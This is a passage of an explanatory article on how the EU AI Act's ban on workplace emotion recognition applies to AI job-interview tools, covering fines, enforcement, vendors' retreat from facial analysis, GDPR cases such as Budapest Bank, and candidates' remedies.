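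The feature uses biometric data, because it analyses the face and voice. It also infers emotions. Whether "confidence" and "disengagement" count as emotions may be debatable, but inferring "enthusiasm" alone is enough. The medical and safety exceptions do not apply, and there is no exception for trying to be fairer. Technology's Legal Edge also concludes that, in practice, the ban covers any AI system that assesses a candidate's emotions in an interview.

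Now suppose the consultancy removes the facial and vocal analysis. Recording and transcribing an interview don't infer emotions, so the ban doesn't cover them. The platform may also summarise what the candidate said or score how well the answers meet the job requirements. On the Commission's reading, it could also describe the language of the transcript as enthusiastic. Colleagues who watch the recording are free to conclude that the candidate looked bored, because the ban applies only to AI.

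The consultancy has to remove the analysis itself, because hiding the "enthusiasm" score changes nothing if the platform still rates faces and voices and uses the ratings in an overall ranking. It also has to check the "insights". A comment that the candidate "sounded hesitant" is outside the ban if the software based it on the candidate's words, but probably not if it based it on their voice. Even after these changes, a platform that evaluates candidates' answers is normally a high-risk system.

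### Two common overstatements

In August 2026, an article on EURES, the EU's job portal, made the ban sound broader than it is. It told jobseekers that the Act bans using AI to infer "emotions, stress levels or personality traits" and give people numerical scores. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) repeated the claim the next day and attributed the EURES article to the European Commission.

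EURES's claim is too broad, because the ban doesn't mention personality and, on the Commission's reading, doesn't cover stress or emotions inferred from text. It is also too narrow, because a system can infer an emotion without giving a score, for example by labelling a candidate "nervous" from their voice. EURES may have included part of the Act's separate ban on social scoring, which does mention personality characteristics. But that ban applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context.

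The Act does not ban AI interviews as such. The European Commission's draft on high-risk systems describes a tool that scores applicants' written or oral answers on linguistic and substantive criteria and ranks the applicants for the next stage. The tool may also process video and sound and talk to applicants through an avatar. The Commission classes it as high-risk, not as prohibited.

EURES reports on a jobseeker in Vienna who felt "dehumanised" by an AI interview. The system kept interrupting, treated short pauses as the end of an answer and made errors in the transcript. None of these faults, though serious, involves inferring an emotion.

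## What follows for vendors, employers and candidates

If the ban covers a feature, the vendor may not sell it for use in interviews and the employer may not use it in them. Each is responsible for its own breach. An employer that trusted a vendor's assurance has still used a prohibited system, though the assurance may help it argue for a smaller fine.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state that a banned AI system in employment is unlawful whatever safeguards its provider or deployer adds, and that the emotion ban is particularly relevant there. A candidate's consent, a bias audit or a recruiter's review of every score therefore doesn't make a prohibited feature lawful. The passage applies to recruitment as well as to the management of existing staff. The draft quotes the Guidelines' broad definition of "workplace" but not their sentence about candidates, so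 it adds little to the argument over what that word covers. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy.

The Act also applies to some companies outside the EU. Article 2 covers any provider that markets a system in the EU, and any provider or deployer elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. If a company in Texas scores applicants in Lisbon and sends the ranking to its Portuguese subsidiary, the Act covers both the company and its vendor. The position is less clear if the applicant in Lisbon wants a remote job with the Texan company and only recruiters in Texas see the score, because the vendor could argue that nobody uses the output in the EU. The GDPR covers that case more easily, since it extends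 to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

Vendors can't avoid the ban by calling a project a pilot. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act exempts research, testing and development. That exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which have separate rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, keeps those tests subject to the prohibitions in Article 5. A vendor can therefore try out an emotion model on paid actors in its own laboratory, but not on people applying for real jobs.

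### Checking an interview tool

An employer that already uses interview software has to find out what it does, and the sales brochure will rarely be enough. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Ask the vendor which signals each feature reads and what it concludes from them. "Behavioural insights" is not an answer. The employer should ask for every label the model can produce, including those that recruiters never see.
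2. Have the vendor remove any emotion feature, or disable it for all recruitment in the EU in a way that individual recruiters can't reverse. The overall ranking must stop using the emotion scores as well.
3. Get written confirmation that names the product and version, and a contract term requiring notice before an update adds face or voice analysis.
4. Keep a dated record of the answers, the settings and any tests, and repeat the check after major updates.

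All of this gives the employer evidence that it took care, but not immunity. The evidence matters because, under Article 99, authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

Employers should also check whether recruiters use AI tools other than the official interview software. A recruiter can upload an interview recording to a general AI assistant and ask which candidate seemed most enthusiastic. If the assistant bases its answer on faces and voices, the employer is using AI to infer emotions, even though the vendor never offered the assistant for that purpose. An internal rule against such uploads would cover this use, which a review of the official software would miss.

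### Fines

Breaching the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99*). For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

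| Company | 7% of turnover | Which limit applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with a turnover of €2 billion | €140 million | The higher | €140 million |
| Employer with a turnover of €300 million | €21 million | The higher | €35 million |
| Vendor with a turnover of €100 million and 500 staff | €7 million | The higher | €35 million |
| Vendor with a turnover of €20 million and 80 staff | €1.4 million | The lower | €1.4 million |

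The vendor with 500 staff faces the highest maximum fine relative to its size, at 35 per cent of its turnover. It is a "small mid-cap", a category for companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 staff. The 2026 amendment extends the lower limit to small mid-caps only for fines under paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 99. Fines for prohibited practices come under paragraph 3, so the lower limit does not apply to them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, omits this restriction and is therefore too broad.

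The small vendor's €1.4 million limit also depends on its ownership. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise takes account of linked companies, so a start-up that belongs to a large group normally doesn't qualify for the lower limit.

These fines are maximums. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated. They can also issue warnings or order a company to stop using a tool. Such an order could do more damage than the fine to a vendor whose only product is emotion scoring.

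### Who can impose them, and since when

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that penalties became available in August 2025 and that enforcement began a year later. The dates differ because the Act's provisions on market surveillance and complaints are in a different chapter from the penalties. A country with its own rules in place could in principle have fined an employer from August 2025, but the Act's full investigative powers are only a few months old. The ban took effect six months before any penalties did, so a fine for conduct in those months would be hard to defend.

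Each member state chooses the authorities that supervise the Act, and in some countries a court has to impose fines. Denmark gave the main role to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the agency whose guidance covers job interviews. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency. An employer with offices in several countries may therefore face several authorities, which may interpret "workplace" differently.

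Since July 2026, the Act's amended Article 75 has given the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. If an AI lab sold an interview tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the lab, while national authorities would still supervise the employers that used the tool. A separate vendor that built its tool on the lab's model would stay under national supervision.

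The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, for each day of delay, to make a company comply with its orders. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, that is up to about €274,000 a day.

### If a court rejected the Commission's reading

If the Court of Justice held that "workplace" doesn't include candidates, an emotion-scoring interview tool would be high-risk under Annex III both as emotion recognition (point 1(c)) and as recruitment software (point 4(a)).

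The vendor would struggle to avoid this classification. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and rating a candidate's emotions to judge their suitability is profiling. Leaving the final decision to a recruiter wouldn't help, because the European Commission, in its draft, considers it enough that the system appreciably influences the decision, for example by producing a shortlist.

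The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Vendors of ordinary recruitment software carry out this check themselves, but vendors of emotion recognition need an outside body to do it unless they have fully applied the official technical standards or equivalent specifications. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A vendor of emotion scores would also have to show acceptable accuracy, which is difficult when nobody can verify what the candidate felt.

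The employer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates that it is using the system in decisions about them. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, so the employer with €2 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €60 million instead of €140 million.

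None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Many articles still give the old date. In August 2026, after the postponement had become law, The Brussels Times reported that human oversight of AI hiring would be mandatory "from 2026". The delay doesn't affect the ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists as in effect.

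The amendment also contains a transitional rule that would matter a great deal if the ban didn't cover candidates. The high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The rule applies to a type and model rather than to each copy, so a vendor that sells one unit before that date may keep selling the same version to new customers. An emotion-scoring tool could then stay in use for years without an accuracy test or a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

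The dispute over one word therefore has large consequences for existing tools sold to private employers. If the ban does not cover them, they could also escape strict regulation for the time being, leaving almost nothing in the AI Act to restrict them apart from the duty to tell candidates about emotion recognition. The transitional rule does not protect prohibited tools, however old, because it expressly leaves Article 5 unaffected.

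### What vendors have done

The best-known retreat from facial analysis in hiring, by the American company HireVue, came before the Commission proposed the AI Act. HireVue sells software that records candidates' answers to set questions and scores them. In 2019, EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, challenging HireVue's claims that it could measure candidates' "emotional intelligence" and "psychological traits" (EPIC, 2021).

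HireVue dropped facial analysis from its assessments in March 2020 but didn't announce this until January 2021. According to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021), the company said its research had shown that language analysis had become better at prediction and that visual analysis no longer added much. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) attributes the decision partly to criticism. Both explanations can be true, since a company has little reason to defend a feature in public if it adds little. If HireVue's finding holds for other products, employers lose little by giving up facial scores, but the finding is one vendor's account of its own software.

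HireVue continued to use biometric signals after it stopped analysing applicants' faces. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that it was still using intonation and behaviour. In the EU today, that would be lawful only if the software did not infer emotions from them. An employer whose vendor says it has stopped facial analysis should also ask whether it analyses voices.

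In June 2022 Microsoft announced that Azure Face, a service other developers could build into such products, would stop inferring emotional states. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and gave existing customers a year to stop using the feature. Retorio, the German company whose coaching product EPIC criticised in 2024, had earlier offered employers personality profiles based on video. When journalists at the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested that software in 2021, the scores changed if an actress put on glasses or a bookshelf appeared behind the speaker. The ban might not have covered those personality scores, but the test shows how easily irrelevant details can affect a judgement drawn from video.

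In the United States, a rejected applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under a Massachusetts law that bars employers from using lie detectors on applicants. He argued that a HireVue interview combined with software that tracked his facial expressions amounted to a lie detector. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and the parties later settled. The Massachusetts law is much older than this technology, and candidates in Europe can also rely on an older law.

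### Data protection law and the Budapest Bank decision

The GDPR applies to interview tools whether or not the ban does, and the AI Act expressly leaves it intact. The GDPR covers transcripts, personality scores and inferred intentions as well as emotions. Data protection authorities in every EU country have enforced it since 2018 and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

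Hungary's data protection authority applied the GDPR to emotion recognition in a case involving Budapest Bank. The bank recorded its customer service calls and used AI to search the recordings for keywords and signs of the speaker's emotional state. The software ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The bank told callers that it recorded the calls, but not that software would analyse their emotions.

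The bank relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its aims against the rights of the people concerned. In February 2022 the authority found that the bank hadn't done this properly. The bank's own assessment had classed the processing as high-risk, but the bank had introduced no effective safeguards. It also hadn't given callers proper information or a real chance to object. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time, and told it to stop analysing emotions in the calls.

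The decision concerned customers and call centre staff rather than candidates, and it doesn't bind authorities elsewhere, but its reasoning fits job interviews well. An employer would have more difficulty showing that its interests prevail, because a candidate may have no other offer, whereas a bank customer who dislikes the analysis can move to another bank. Consent is unlikely to solve the problem, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and a candidate may reasonably fear being rejected for refusing.

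The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An interview ranking that recruiters follow almost automatically could count as one too.

### What a candidate can do

Before the interview, a candidate can ask the employer whether software will analyse their face, voice or movements, what it will infer, and whether they can be interviewed without it. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to inform people exposed to a permitted emotion recognition system. An employer that uses a prohibited system is unlikely to disclose it, so the absence of a notice is only weak evidence that no system is in use.

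After the interview, the candidate's most useful tool is an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR. It entitles them to a copy of their personal data, including the recording, scores and rankings, normally within a month. They should ask for these by name and soon, before the employer deletes them. If the decision was automated, the employer must also explain the logic behind it. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that such an explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in terms the person can understand.

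Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on Annex III systems a right to an explanation. The amendment didn't postpone that article, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so candidates probably can't rely on that right before December 2027.

A candidate who suspects a breach can complain to several bodies:

- The national authority that supervises the AI Act can investigate the ban itself. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain, and the candidate doesn't have to prove that the tool affected the result.
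- The data protection authority can deal with missing information, an ignored access request or an unlawful analysis. It must handle the complaint and report on its progress, and the candidate can go to court if it doesn't.
- An equality body can help if the tool disadvantages people because of, for example, a disability that affects facial movement or speech. Under the European Union's amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the AI Act.

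The data protection authority is often the best place for a candidate to complain first, because its powers don't depend on whether "workplace" includes candidates. The candidate can complain to the AI Act authority at the same time.

Compensation is harder to get. The AI Act gives candidates no right to damages, so they would have to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or national law. They would need to show actual harm, and proving that an emotion score led to their rejection would require the employer's records.
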